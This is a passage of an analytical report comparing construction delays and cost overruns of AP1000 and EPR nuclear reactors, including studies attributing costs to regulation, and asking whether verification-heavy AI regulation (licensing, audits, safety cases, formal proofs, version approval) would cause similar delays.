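The Chinese AP1000s still took 108 months on average, about twice as long as promised and only 17 months less than each Vogtle unit. The Idaho study estimates that Westinghouse's bankruptcy added ten months to Vogtle's construction and the pandemic added three to six. Without those two events, Vogtle's construction time would have been within four months of the Chinese average.

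Reactors without the new wall took almost as long to build, which seriously weakens the argument in Atomic Insights that the aircraft rule did much of its harm during construction, by leaving the drawings unfinished. The comparison doesn't cover the year or so that the rule probably added before first concrete. It is also inexact. Vogtle started four years after Sanmen and could learn from it, which might hide some of the delay the rule caused, but Vogtle's crews had much less experience, which would make the rule's effect look larger than it was.

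The best-documented cause of the Chinese delay was a set of pumps, but Adams could reply that the rule slowed the Chinese units too. World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse work to finalise AP1000* reports that in 2007 a Westinghouse manager said the company wanted "one and only one design" everywhere, apart from differences in sites and grid frequency. An interview in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes the piping inside the containment as almost the same in China and at Vogtle, down to the documents and identification numbers. If the same engineers served both countries, redesigning the American wall could have held up Chinese drawings.

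### Pumps that went back to America

In most pressurised-water reactors, the shaft of a coolant pump passes through a seal that can leak if it loses cooling. Westinghouse avoided this by putting the pump and its motor in one sealed casing. This design is simpler to operate and maintain, but much harder to manufacture.

The American manufacturer's pumps failed repeatedly in testing. Wikipedia's *Sanmen Nuclear Power Station* records that three went back to the United States in 2013 because of a fault in the impeller blades, which push the water. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2015 that new pumps had reached Sanmen only at the end of 2014. Pumps that crews could install did not arrive until 30 December 2015, after the site's staff had waited four years.

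These pumps failed because they were hard to make. No regulator had changed a rule about them, and Westinghouse had chosen the sealed type, partly for safety, long before construction.

The wait for pumps doesn't explain the whole delay, because construction was late well before the plants needed them. On average, crews at Sanmen and Haiyang took 1,641 days, or 54 months, to lift the top onto the steel containment vessel. By then the plants should have been about to enter service. Later Chinese units reached the same point in 797 days. Compared with those units, the first four had already lost 28 months, just over half of their average overrun. Managers may have let some work slow down once they knew the pumps would be late. But the design was also still changing. In October 2013 Li Yulun, a former vice-president of the company that owns Sanmen, complained publicly about the repeated changes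 and said that nobody had tested the result.

Some of those changes were for safety. The Idaho study lists revisions to meet new standards after the Fukushima accident among the causes of delay, along with supply problems and difficulty coordinating modular construction. China stopped approving new plants in March 2011 and inspected those it was building, but the World Nuclear Association says construction continued.

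A 2012 government plan allows a rough guess at the cost of these improvements. It suggested spending 80 billion yuan on safety at 41 reactors, an average of just under 2 billion each. The reported cost of Sanmen's two units rose from 32.4 billion yuan in 2008 to 50 billion. If each unit had needed the average safety spending, that would account for 22% of the increase. They probably needed less, because the AP1000 could already cool itself without outside power, the main capability the Fukushima reactors had lacked.

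In February 2018, CleanTechnica's *Safety Problems Again Delay China's Sanmen Westinghouse AP1000 Nuclear Energy Project* cited a China Daily report that officials had postponed fuel loading over safety concerns. The reactor started up that June, so this postponement can account for only a small part of the delay of nearly five years.

### Second units at Vogtle and Hinkley Point

If an unsettled design caused much of the trouble, later copies should go better. The second reactor on each site is a poor test of this.

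Vogtle 4 cost about 20% less than Vogtle 3, according to US Department of Energy figures that the Idaho study quotes. Its crews completed important tests 38% to 76% faster, and requests for help from engineers fell by about half. Yet Unit 4 took about as long to build as Unit 3. The two units shared a workforce, so rework on Unit 3 kept people away from Unit 4. The Idaho researchers found no consistent improvement in the time between construction milestones. They say labour hours for each task would show how much the crews had learned, but the owners have not published those hours.

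Part of the 20% saving may also come from accounting, if training and preparation that both units used were charged to Unit 3. In any case, requests to amend the licences continued through almost the whole construction period, so Vogtle 4 was not a copy of a finished plant.

The second unit at Hinkley Point C is far from complete. According to the Cour des comptes, EDF plans for Unit 2 to enter service 12 months after Unit 1. Construction of Unit 2 also started about a year later, so under this plan both units would take about the same time to build. Individual jobs may still take fewer hours on Unit 2, which would lower its cost without changing the opening date.

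Experience from other EPRs has so far made Hinkley's forecast longer. When EDF launched the project, it allowed 78 months from the completion of the reactor's base slab. It raised this to 96 months in 2022 and to between 120 and 144 in 2024. The Cour says EDF based the 2024 change on how long pipes, cables and equipment had taken to install at other EPR sites. Hinkley's builders may be learning quickly even as the forecast gets longer, because the same experience has corrected an estimate that was too low.

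### China's later AP1000s

After its first four AP1000s, China waited years before ordering more. Nuclear Engineering International quoted one view that Chinese utilities had little confidence left in Westinghouse or the AP1000. Construction resumed with two Chinese versions of the design, the larger CAP1400 from 2019 and the CAP1000 from 2022.

The Idaho study, published in June 2025, compares the CAP1000s with the first four AP1000s. CA20, CA01 and CA03 are large modules.

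| Milestone | First four units, average days from first concrete | Later units, average days |
|---|---|---|
| CA20, part of the auxiliary building | 143 | 74 |
| CA01, which surrounds the steam generators | 314 | 197 |
| CA03, part of the emergency water tank | 684 | 346 |
| Reactor vessel | 1,249 | 547 |
| Top of the containment vessel | 1,641 | 797 |

The average reduction is 48%, and news from 2026 is consistent with it. On 10 February, crews lifted the top onto the containment vessel of Xudabao 1, 830 days after first concrete (World Nuclear News, *Domes hoisted at Chinese CAP1000 units*). The same month, about 44 months into construction, Sanmen 3 passed its cold tests, in which engineers put the cooling circuits under pressure before heating them (uraniumunleashed, *Nuclear Executive Summary*). Sanmen 1, by comparison, had no usable pumps until its 81st month. Sanmen 3 has since passed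 its containment tests, and hot testing is still to come (World Nuclear News, *Containment tests completed at Sanmen 3*).

No CAP1000 has entered service yet. Haiyang 3 and 4 were planned to take 56 months, and they and Sanmen 3 should start in 2027. The first four AP1000s lost a lot of time after their containments were closed, so early progress does not guarantee an early finish. The only follow-on unit completed so far is a CAP1400 at Shidao Bay, which was connected to the grid in about 64 months. That was 39% less time than the first four AP1000s took, but eight months more than planned.

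Between the two series, Chinese engineers adapted the plant to national standards, moved more than 80% of its content to Chinese suppliers and changed the modules that had been hard to fit together. They did this before construction, when changes are cheap. So the Chinese record is stronger evidence for finishing a design before building it than for never changing one.

The later units also had to meet stricter safety rules. China adopted a new nuclear safety plan in 2012 that explicitly included international standards. The wall has changed too, and Haiyang 4's outer dome rests on a steel-and-concrete composite structure. Shang and Huang, who work at the Shanghai institute that designs these reactors, say in *SC Wall Integrity and Serviceability Analysis Regarding Safe Shutdown-Earthquake (SSE) Scenario* (2019) that such walls protect against aircraft crashes and are faster to build. The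 Idaho researchers maintain that no Chinese unit has the same level of aircraft protection as the American ones. Both statements can be true if China uses a similar wall but sets a lower requirement for it.

This is the best evidence from either programme that strict requirements need not slow construction if designers know them in advance. It doesn't show whether late safety changes or poor preparation did more harm the first time, because the later units had settled rules, finished drawings and experienced suppliers all at once.

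The cost savings are less certain. Haiyang 3 and 4 have a budget of about 40 billion yuan, and a similar pair at Lianjiang has one of 37.8 billion. Sanmen 1 and 2 reportedly cost 50 billion. But the budgets are forecasts, and the first forecast for Sanmen 1 and 2 was 32.4 billion.

American builders might not repeat the improvement. In the Idaho researchers' moderate projection, the next pair of AP1000s in the United States would take seven years and the fourth pair five and a half, and the cost per kilowatt would fall from Vogtle's $15,000 to $10,000 and then $6,200. The projection depends on utilities ordering plants without long gaps. Three of the ten authors also work for Alva Energy, a nuclear company, and the reviewers included two Westinghouse employees.

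### How far the Chinese figures can be trusted

Construction times are fairly safe to compare because first concrete and grid connection are public events, but costs are not. Sanmen's reported total of $7.3bn is about a fifth of the Idaho study's figure for Vogtle, but no independent auditor has published an account of the Sanmen figure. Chinese wages are also much lower, which affects cost more than time, although cheap labour makes it easier to add another crew to a late job.

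Electricity prices offer a weak check on the reported costs. In 2013 the government set a standard price of 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour for new nuclear plants. In 2019 Sanmen, Haiyang and Taishan were selling power at between 0.414 and 0.435 yuan, according to the World Nuclear Association. If the plants had cost far more than reported, their owners would have struggled at those prices. However, state-owned companies can accept poor returns for a long time, and cheap state finance would hide part of the cost of a delay.

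The six reactors also amount to little more than two independent cases of what delayed the first Chinese units, one for each design. Construction of the four AP1000s started over 14 months, but all four entered service within four months of one another because they were waiting for the same kind of pump. Haiyang 2 took ten months less than Sanmen 1 mostly because it started later.

Finally, a plant that opens sooner may have faults that a slower project would have caught. Taishan 1 shut down for a year in July 2021, during its second operating cycle, because of damage to the metal tubes that hold its fuel. The Cour des comptes says its output remained very low until the end of 2023. Adding the year's shutdown to its construction time gives 122 months, still far less than Flamanville's 216. The problem may lie in the EPR's design rather than in hasty construction, since the auditors also report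 changes to the way water flows at the bottom of the reactor vessel at both Taishan and Flamanville, and say that Olkiluoto's owner has yet to decide what to do about its own.

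## What cost studies attribute to safety regulation

China's reactors had a different regulator, busier suppliers and, later, better drawings, so comparing countries cannot show how much regulation alone contributed to costs. Economists and engineers have tried to isolate its share through detailed cost studies, mostly of American plants from the 1970s and 1980s. Their estimates differ widely, largely because they count different things.

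One rule can raise costs in several ways. If a regulator asks for a stronger wall, the designer adds steel, which appears in the accounts as material. The crew waits while inspectors check the extra welds, and the wait appears as low productivity. If the request comes late, the rework can also lower morale and slow the crew further. A researcher who counts only the wait for inspectors will therefore find a smaller effect than one who counts all of these costs.

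The last edition of a US government cost database, from 1988, attributed rising costs to several interrelated causes. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) summarises them as new safety rules, designers' reactions to those rules, rework, inflexible quality requirements, managers' preoccupation with inspectors, and low morale, which the database attributed to all the other causes.

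### Later copies that cost more

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared the overnight costs of 107 American nuclear plants and found that costs rose by about 115% each time total capacity doubled. Published forecasts assume that costs fall by 1% to 10% with each doubling, as they should if builders learn from each copy of a reactor. In case the average hid some successes, the researchers also looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built most, and found that costs rose for all four. The first plant was the cheapest of its type for three of the designs and among the cheapest for the fourth.

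This is strong evidence that repetition does not guarantee savings, but it does little to explain why, because later copies had to meet newer rules and plants with the same reactor often differed in other ways. Copies have done better elsewhere. *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020), from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, describes a fall in costs of more than 50% between the first and fourth units at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, where the Korean builders already had a reference plant at home.

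In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, to see whether the American experience was typical. They found that costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some places and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

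In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) argued that the original study was selective with its data, ignored problems with the French figures and included misleading costs from early experimental and demonstration reactors. They also objected to its use of overnight costs, which leave out interest. This omission matters here because delay, which adds interest, is one of the main ways regulation could cost money. Interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later, according to figures that Eash-Gates and colleagues quote.

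Even if Lovering and colleagues are right, their comparison suggests only that something about the United States made its reactors expensive, without measuring how much regulation contributed. The cause could be rules that changed during construction, but the American industry was also unusually fragmented.

### Engineers, supervisors and slower crews

Eash-Gates and colleagues then used the government database to compare the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987 across 61 accounts. They calculated each account's share of the total increase. Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase, although the reactor design stayed the same. The largest increases were in engineering offices, site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

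Not all of the 72% is the cost of regulation, since bad drawings and delay also raise indirect costs.

Work on site also slowed down. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the volume of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40% between 1976 and 1987, and the volume of concrete by 50%. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell by only about 14% over the period they studied. Nuclear productivity dropped most sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident, which suggests that the response to the accident contributed a lot to the decline.

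In the 1980 survey, craft workers reported losing about 30 hours of a 40-hour week, but they attributed only 2.6 of those hours to waiting for inspections. By that count, inspections directly caused about 9% of the lost time, though rule changes may also explain some of the rework, missing materials and overcrowding. A 1988 analysis from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cited by the Nuclear Energy Agency, concluded that rework and delays outside the workers' control reduced productivity more than any lack of skill or effort. That category includes design changes, missed lead times and inspections, so regulators and managers were both responsible for some of the causes.

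Productivity was far worse at the AP1000 sites at Vogtle and V.C. Summer, where crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. The factory-built modules did not raise average productivity, perhaps because workers lacked training and the modules needed extra quality checks.

Estimators had some warning of this, because after Three Mile Island work at American nuclear sites was already, on average, two to three times slower than the guidelines assume. Much of the gap at Vogtle and V.C. Summer must still have come from the projects themselves, whose mismanagement other investigators have documented. The figures combine many tasks, so they cannot show how much of the time was spent on inspections.

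### A 30% share of one building

To examine the causes more closely, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled one structure, the containment building. They chose it because it is the largest safety structure in a plant and has a simple shape they could measure from published drawings. For its foundation, walls and dome, they multiplied the volume of each material by the cost of buying and installing a cubic metre of it. The installation cost per cubic metre is the hourly wage divided by the volume a worker installs in an hour.

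When several of these variables change together, their effects multiply, and it is not obvious how to divide the increase between them. Suppose a wall costs 100. If its thickness doubles and each cubic metre becomes 50% more expensive to build, the wall costs 300. The extra thickness alone would have added 100, and the higher cost per cubic metre alone would have added 50. The remaining 50 of the 200 increase arises only because both changed.

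The researchers divide the whole increase using logarithms. If the cost goes from C₁ to C₂, and one variable alone would have multiplied it by g, that variable's contribution is

(C₂ − C₁) × ln(g) / ln(C₂/C₁)

In the example, the thickness contributes 200 × ln(2)/ln(3), or about 126, of the 200, and the more expensive work contributes the remaining 74 or so.

The direct cost of the containment more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and about 80% of the rise came after 1987, with the change to the AP1000 design. In the older plants, a thin steel liner and the concrete around it resisted forces together. Passive cooling requires air to flow between the steel and the concrete, so each layer has to resist forces by itself. The AP1000's steel shell is therefore five times thicker than the old liner, and this added thickness was the largest reason for the increase after 1987.

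The formula can show that thicker steel or slower work raised the cost, but not why the steel was thicker or the work slower. To identify the reasons, the researchers relied on their engineering knowledge and on patents, journal papers and other published evidence. They attributed about 30% of the rise from 1976 to 2017 to research and development, which includes changes such as a new design. They attributed about another 30% to "process interference, safety", meaning the effect of inspectors and other safety staff on the work. They attributed most of the rest to "worsening despite doing", their name for declines in performance, such as falling morale, that experience failed to correct.

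There are good reasons to think that 30% is too low as a measure of everything done for safety:

- Westinghouse chose passive cooling partly to make the plant safer, but the thicker shell counts as research and development.
- The NRC's quality standards became more specific during the 1970s. The researchers put some of the resulting slowdown under research and development too.
- Constant rule changes can damage morale, which counts as worsening despite doing.

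The share is below about 60%, because that figure assumes all the research and development was for safety. Westinghouse also wanted a simpler plant that would be easier to build.

The 30% figure may also be too high for a whole plant, because inspectors probably pay more attention to the containment than to the turbine hall. The containment's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987. If it made up a similar share of the plant's cost increase, the researchers have attributed only about 1% of that increase to safety interference, and the rest of the plant could be quite different. They argue that their findings about materials and labour should apply to other structures built on site, which is reasonable, but the division between causes may not apply as well. That division also covers only direct costs, although indirect costs had caused most of the earlier increase.

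A bigger problem for the AP1000 is that a rise in cost between 1976 and 2017 is not an overrun. When Vogtle's owners made their estimate, they knew that the plant would have a thick steel shell. They did not allow for slow work on site, so that slow work is more relevant to the overrun.

### Rules at the start and changes along the way

The US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) comes closer to separating early requirements from late ones. It covers plants begun between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 prices, the average overnight cost was $623 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966–67 and $2,346 for those begun in 1974–75.

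The study had no good measure of how much regulation a plant faced. Counting the rules worked no better than using the date when construction began, so the study used the date. With other factors held constant, costs rose by about 9% for each year later that construction began. This figure combines the effect of stricter rules with that of the industry's growing experience. If experience reduced costs, the effect of the rules alone was larger than 9%.

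The statisticians treated construction time separately. A plant that took 1% longer to build had an overnight cost about 1.2% higher, even though overnight cost excludes interest. They did not think time itself raised the cost. A long project gives regulators more time to change the rules, but is also likely to have idle workers, low morale and weak managers.

Eight years of growth at 9% a year roughly doubles the cost. Average construction time rose 45%, from 91 to 132 months, which is associated with a further cost increase of about 56%. Dividing the rise in overnight cost by the same logarithmic method as for the containment gives a rough split, with the starting date accounting for about half and construction time for about a third.

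If that is roughly right, half of the increase came from requirements already in force when construction began and anything else that changed from year to year, while late safety changes and bad management together account for the other third. The calculation is crude, because it applies averages from only 11 early and 14 later plants. The statisticians could not separate late safety changes from bad management either, and they called for detailed studies of individual plants.

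Utilities that managed their own construction built plants for about 35% less than those that hired an outside contractor to manage it. Their costs also fell as they gained experience, whereas a contractor's experience had no measurable effect on costs. Some of the 35% difference may arise because only capable utilities chose to manage construction themselves.

Plant size also affected cost, which is relevant to the EPR. A plant 25% larger should have cost 12% less per kilowatt, but it also took about 18% longer to build, and the longer construction was associated with a 22% higher cost, which more than cancelled the saving.

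The Nuclear Energy Agency is more confident that late changes caused the overruns. It argues that overruns depend less on how strict the rules are than on whether they stay the same during construction. Its best example is France, where EDF added safety features to each new series of reactors from the 1970s onwards, but regulators seldom imposed changes on plants under construction. French costs were much lower than American ones, though EDF also controlled quality and costs closely, so stable rules were not its only advantage.

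At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the budget rose from $136m in 1967 to $650m in 1977. A 1978 study that the agency cites attributed $398m of the increase, or 77%, to changes that the NRC required and their knock-on effects. This is the highest share in any of these studies, but it comes from one plant. Unless the study corrected for inflation, some of the $398m reflects rising prices.

The agency separately estimated the cost of adapting a reactor to another country's rules. Its experts assumed that the safety-related parts of the plant would need 30% more material and equipment, and considerably more labour for construction and licensing. On those assumptions, the cost of engineering, equipment and construction rises by 30%, and labour accounts for 25 of the 30 percentage points. The result depends heavily on the experts' assumptions, so it is useful mainly as a sign that paperwork and engineering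 could cost far more than the extra material and equipment.

The agency's own data also support the rival explanation. In a group of recent projects, those that started with more complete designs cost much less, and design completion could statistically account for about 80% of the variation in cost. But countries that finish their designs first, such as South Korea, also tend to have experienced suppliers.

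### Who causes an overrun and who is paid for it

A bill shows who was paid but not who made the work necessary. For example, if an engineer sends a faulty drawing to a factory, the owner may have to pay the factory for lost time, the construction crew for waiting, the engineer for a new drawing and the bank for extra interest.

In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate both sides. The researchers, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Idaho National Laboratory, compared two model plants from the 1988 database. One represents a typical American reactor entering service in 1987, with an overnight cost of $2.53bn and a construction time of 98 months. The other represents the cheapest plants of the time, at $1.46bn and 72 months. The researchers treat the difference as the overrun,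 which comes to 26 months and, with interest at 4%, $1.31bn.

| Party | Cost overrun caused | Delay caused | Cost overrun received as payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 41% | 28% | 38% |
| Construction contractors | 26% | 19% | 31% |
| Regulator | 22% | 13% | 0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 40% | 13% |
| Lenders | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Most of the 22% attributed to the regulator comes from Forsyth and colleagues' assumption that the NRC caused all the rework due to unfinished designs. To estimate that rework, they assumed that the engineers were of medium skill and the contractors somewhat better, calculated how much rework this would cause, and attributed the rest to unfinished designs. They blamed the NRC because it often ordered changes during construction in that period, but they acknowledge that designers and managers would share the blame.

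Small changes to these assumptions change the results substantially. If the contractors had medium skill, their share of the cost overrun would rise from 26% to 38%, and by the model's equations the regulator's share would fall to about 10%. If the regulator were responsible for inspection delays but none of the unfinished design, its share would be about 2%. At Vogtle and Flamanville, where companies started with unfinished designs largely for their own reasons, 22% is probably too high for this kind of rework.

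The delay figures are no more certain. The researchers attributed 40% of the delay, or 9.4 months, to suppliers because rework and low productivity could not explain those months.

Comparing the two model plants is more informative than dividing the blame. Both represent reactors that the same regulator approved in the same period, yet the typical one cost 74% more than the other before interest. Good management could apparently avoid much of the excess, although some of the cheaper plants may have been further along when the rules changed. The comparison also leaves out any costs the rules added for even the best builders.

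Reactor builders end up in court so often partly because those who cause extra costs are not always the ones who pay them. In the model, construction contractors on a fixed-price contract lose about $61m of profit because of other people's mistakes. At Vogtle, owners and contractors were fighting over $800m for delays in regulatory approvals before anyone had poured the first nuclear concrete. Sorting an owner's bills by recipient therefore can't show the regulator's share, because most of the cost of the NRC's decisions would appear in bills from engineers and contractors.

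### How the estimates compare

Folz's figures for Flamanville are the only breakdown by cause for a completed EPR, and there is none like it for the AP1000. The shares below come from older American plants, hypothetical plants or a single building, and some measure rising costs rather than overruns. They are most useful for showing how much the share attributed to regulation depends on what a researcher counts as regulation.

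| Study | Period | Method | Share attributed to regulation | What the share leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eash-Gates and colleagues, whole plant | 1976–87 | Comparison of 61 cost accounts | None given; 72% of the rise was in indirect costs | The reasons why indirect costs rose |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues, containment | 1976–2017 | Engineering model and judgement about causes | About 30% of the rise | Design changes made for safety, indirect costs, interest and the rest of the plant |
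| Energy Information Administration | Plants begun 1966–77 | Statistical comparison of plants | No separate share; costs rose 9% a year from rules and experience combined | Rule changes during construction, which it could not separate from bad management |
| Lovering and colleagues | From the first reactors onwards | Overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries | None given | Interest, and any direct measure of regulation |
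| Nuclear Energy Agency, Davis-Besse | 1967–77 | Earlier study of one plant | 77% of the increase | All other plants, and possibly inflation |
| Nuclear Energy Agency, adapting a design | Hypothetical plant | Expert judgement | 30% added to the cost of engineering, equipment and construction | Delay and interest |
| Forsyth and colleagues | Plants entering service in 1987 | Model of the gap between typical and cheap plants | 22% of the extra cost and 13% of the delay | What the rules cost even the best builders |

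## Whether heavily verified AI would be delayed in the same way: the arguments

The evidence from reactors applies to AI only if safety requirements would slow an AI project through the same steps. Many writers have compared nuclear regulation with AI regulation, but no known published comparison bases its argument on the EPR or the AP1000. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and mentions neither design. Much of that literature is about weapons, treaties and international agencies. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* comes closest, but mentions Vogtle 3 only in a footnote about dates.

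### Nuclear power as a model and as a warning

Supporters of AI licensing argue that if an accident could be too harmful for society to learn by trial and error, the company should have to show beforehand that its product is safe. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggest that governments could require a licence to release the most capable models widely, and perhaps to develop them. They cite power generation, air travel, drug manufacturing and banking as industries that already require licences. They would require licences only for the riskiest work, where other kinds of rule seem inadequate.

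The idea has had support from within the AI industry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The legal scholar Sunstein (2026) also cites the NRC as a precedent in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026), so he evidently accepts some delay.

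Opponents of strict rules often argue that regulators killed nuclear power and should not get the chance to do the same to AI. An AI Impacts essay gives a longer version of that history but draws a different conclusion. It argues that the NRC kept tightening its requirements until new American plants became uneconomical, and that the same could happen to AI while the rest of society carried on much as before. Someone who expects great benefits from AI could accept this history and regret such an outcome for AI.

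Whether regulation was the main obstacle to building reactors is open to dispute. In the LessWrong post *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) points out that the NRC licensed fourteen reactors during the revival of the 2000s, but companies built only two. A refusal to approve plants cannot explain why the other twelve were not built. Cheap natural gas and flat electricity demand are possible explanations, though the cost of meeting licence conditions may also have discouraged some owners.

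This argument is mostly about reactors that nobody ordered. The EPR and AP1000 show what can happen after a company has committed to building a reactor, so they are a better guide to the situation of a developer already training a model.

Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, wants AI companies to adopt nuclear safety engineering, in which regulators examine every component, even the concrete, because small failures can combine into large ones. But she opposes a general licence for AI. AI systems consist of ordinary hardware and software, so she expects any legal definition of AI to be too broad, and a licence based on it to restrict basic building blocks to a privileged few.

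The American security think tank CNAS (2025) argues for early oversight on the grounds that accidents damage an industry. Its example is Germany, which shut down all 17 of its reactors and came to depend more on Russian fossil fuels. The rise in American reactor costs after Three Mile Island supports this argument. If a serious AI accident led to hurried legislation, projects already under way would face similar late safety changes.

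Nuclear-style licensing is also only one way to regulate AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reported that industry and government might soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

### What a developer would have to show

Verification-heavy deployment means releasing an AI system only after its developer has shown that it is safe. The developer can show this in several ways, some of which affect the work earlier than others.

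The simplest method is to test the finished model before release. Testers ask it for dangerous help, set it tasks that would reveal harmful abilities, or try to get past its safeguards. In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer do the testing or check how the developer did it. Some of the works Hatz reviews propose that private auditors examine a company's management and security, and that a public body test the model for the most serious dangers.

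In a safety case, the developer must also explain why the test results justify releasing the system. One published template, cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), uses an "inability" argument, which holds that the model is safe to release because it is not capable of a serious cyberattack. Once a model is capable of one, the developer needs another argument, for example that its safeguards will prevent misuse. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* sets out to rethink the foundations of safety cases, so people have not yet agreed on what a good one contains.

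Formal proof is the most demanding form of verification. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe methods with three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a precise statement of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will stay within those limits. Above some level of risk or capability, they would require developers to provide evidence strong enough to justify high confidence that a system is safe. They argue that systems with safety guarantees could remain competitive with systems without them. Dalrymple has pursued the idea in Safeguarded AI, a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

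A proof can be valid but rest on a wrong or incomplete description of the world. EDF and Areva did the arithmetic for the EPR's two control platforms correctly, but they assumed that the platforms would fail independently. A proof about an AI system could likewise leave out the way the system eventually fails.

Proof would probably cost more than tests or audits, but it might cause fewer late surprises because engineers have to design the system around it from the start. Tests and audits find problems after the developer has paid for training.

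### Requirements that change during development

Reactor projects last long enough for the rules to change several times. Suppose that important rules change once every two years on average, at random times. A ten-year reactor project will then meet five changes on average. An AI project that lasts six months will meet a quarter of one, and its chance of meeting any change at all is

1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

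This is a large advantage for AI, but it depends on rules changing equally often in both fields. AI rules are newer, and if they changed every three months, they would change twice on average during the same project.

What a developer must do to meet safety requirements can also change while the law stays the same, because a model may turn out to have abilities its developer did not plan for. If the model becomes much better at hacking than expected, a safety case based on its inability to do serious harm that way fails, and the developer needs safeguards it had not designed. Reactor builders rarely have this problem, because a reactor does not acquire new functions during construction.

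Vague rules may cause more trouble than changing ones. A law that required "adequate" evidence from AI developers could lead to years of argument about what that word means, as the French order on pressure equipment did. A short project does not help much, because the disagreement could outlast several models.

### Connected parts and fixed versions

The parts of an AI model are at least as closely connected as the parts of Hinkley Point C that engineers had to redesign together. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that together determine how the model behaves. Further training to remove one fault can change other behaviour, and engineers have no drawing on which to trace these effects, so they must repeat tests that the model has already passed.

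How much delay this causes depends on how often a repair creates a new fault. Suppose that each full round of tests takes two weeks, and that after every repair there is a probability q that the next round finds something else to correct. The expected number of rounds after the first repair is

1/(1 − q)

If q is 50%, the developer needs two more rounds, or four weeks. If q is 90%, it needs ten rounds, or twenty weeks. No reactor project could repeat all its tests so quickly, but twenty weeks is a long time for a product that may be out of date within a year.

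Developers can avoid some of this by putting safeguards outside the model. They can then change a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or a limit on which files the system may open, without altering the weights. Testers still have to check the new safeguard and how it works with the model, but the model's other behaviour stays the same.

A regulator, however, may approve only one exact version of a model, and has good reason to. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours requiring approval for the most capable models, warns that a company could deploy an entirely different model from the one approved. Checking for such a switch is easier with software than with a building. A short digital fingerprint, calculated from the model's file, shows whether anybody has changed it, whereas Vogtle's builders and the NRC disagreed over whether reinforcing bars in the foundation matched the drawings.

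But strict control of versions would bring back one of the worst features of the AP1000 licence, the slow approval of changes. At Vogtle, a licence amendment took 223 days on average. AI companies may want to change a model or its safeguards every few weeks, and some of these changes correct dangerous faults. If every change needed approval, users would have to keep the faulty version while the company waited for approval to fix it. A regulator could avoid this by deciding in advance which changes need approval and which need only a record, as the NRC tried to do. This would be hard for AI systems because a small change can have effects that nobody expects.

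### Too few reviewers, and companies that do argue back

AI regulators would face a shortage of qualified people like the one that slowed work on Olkiluoto's control system, and would have to compete with AI companies for recruits. According to several works in Hatz's review, a regulator needs deep technical expertise of its own. Even an established agency can lose that expertise. The trade publication Fierce Network reported that the Trump administration proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8% and removing nearly 200 posts, while expecting the agency to license a new generation of reactors.

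A shortage of reviewers lengthens waiting times disproportionately. Suppose that a single team takes a month on average to review a model, that reviews vary widely in length, and that requests arrive at random. By a standard queueing formula, a new request waits an average of one month before its review starts if the team is busy half the time, and nine months if the team is busy 90% of the time. Only a few companies make the most capable models, which should keep the number of requests down, unless every update counts as a new request.

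AI companies seem much less afraid of challenging regulators than the British nuclear operators Fingleton described. Khlaaf reports that Altman described the European Union's AI Act as "over-regulating" and said OpenAI would cease to operate if it could not comply. She believes the industry's lobbying succeeded in reducing attention to present harms.

But these companies were arguing about a proposed law, and they might become more careful if a single agency had to approve each of their releases. Sunstein thinks recent Supreme Court decisions make it unlikely that Congress could create an independent AI commission. If a president can dismiss the officials, they may be the ones afraid to object, rather than the companies, which would make the review quicker but less useful.

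### Repeated training and idle data centres

Retraining a large model is the nearest equivalent of tearing out concrete. Suppose a company uses $10bn of computing equipment that loses a quarter of its original value each year, and that borrowing costs 7%. Each month of use then costs about $270m, before electricity and staff. Repeating a four-month training run would cost about $1.1bn.

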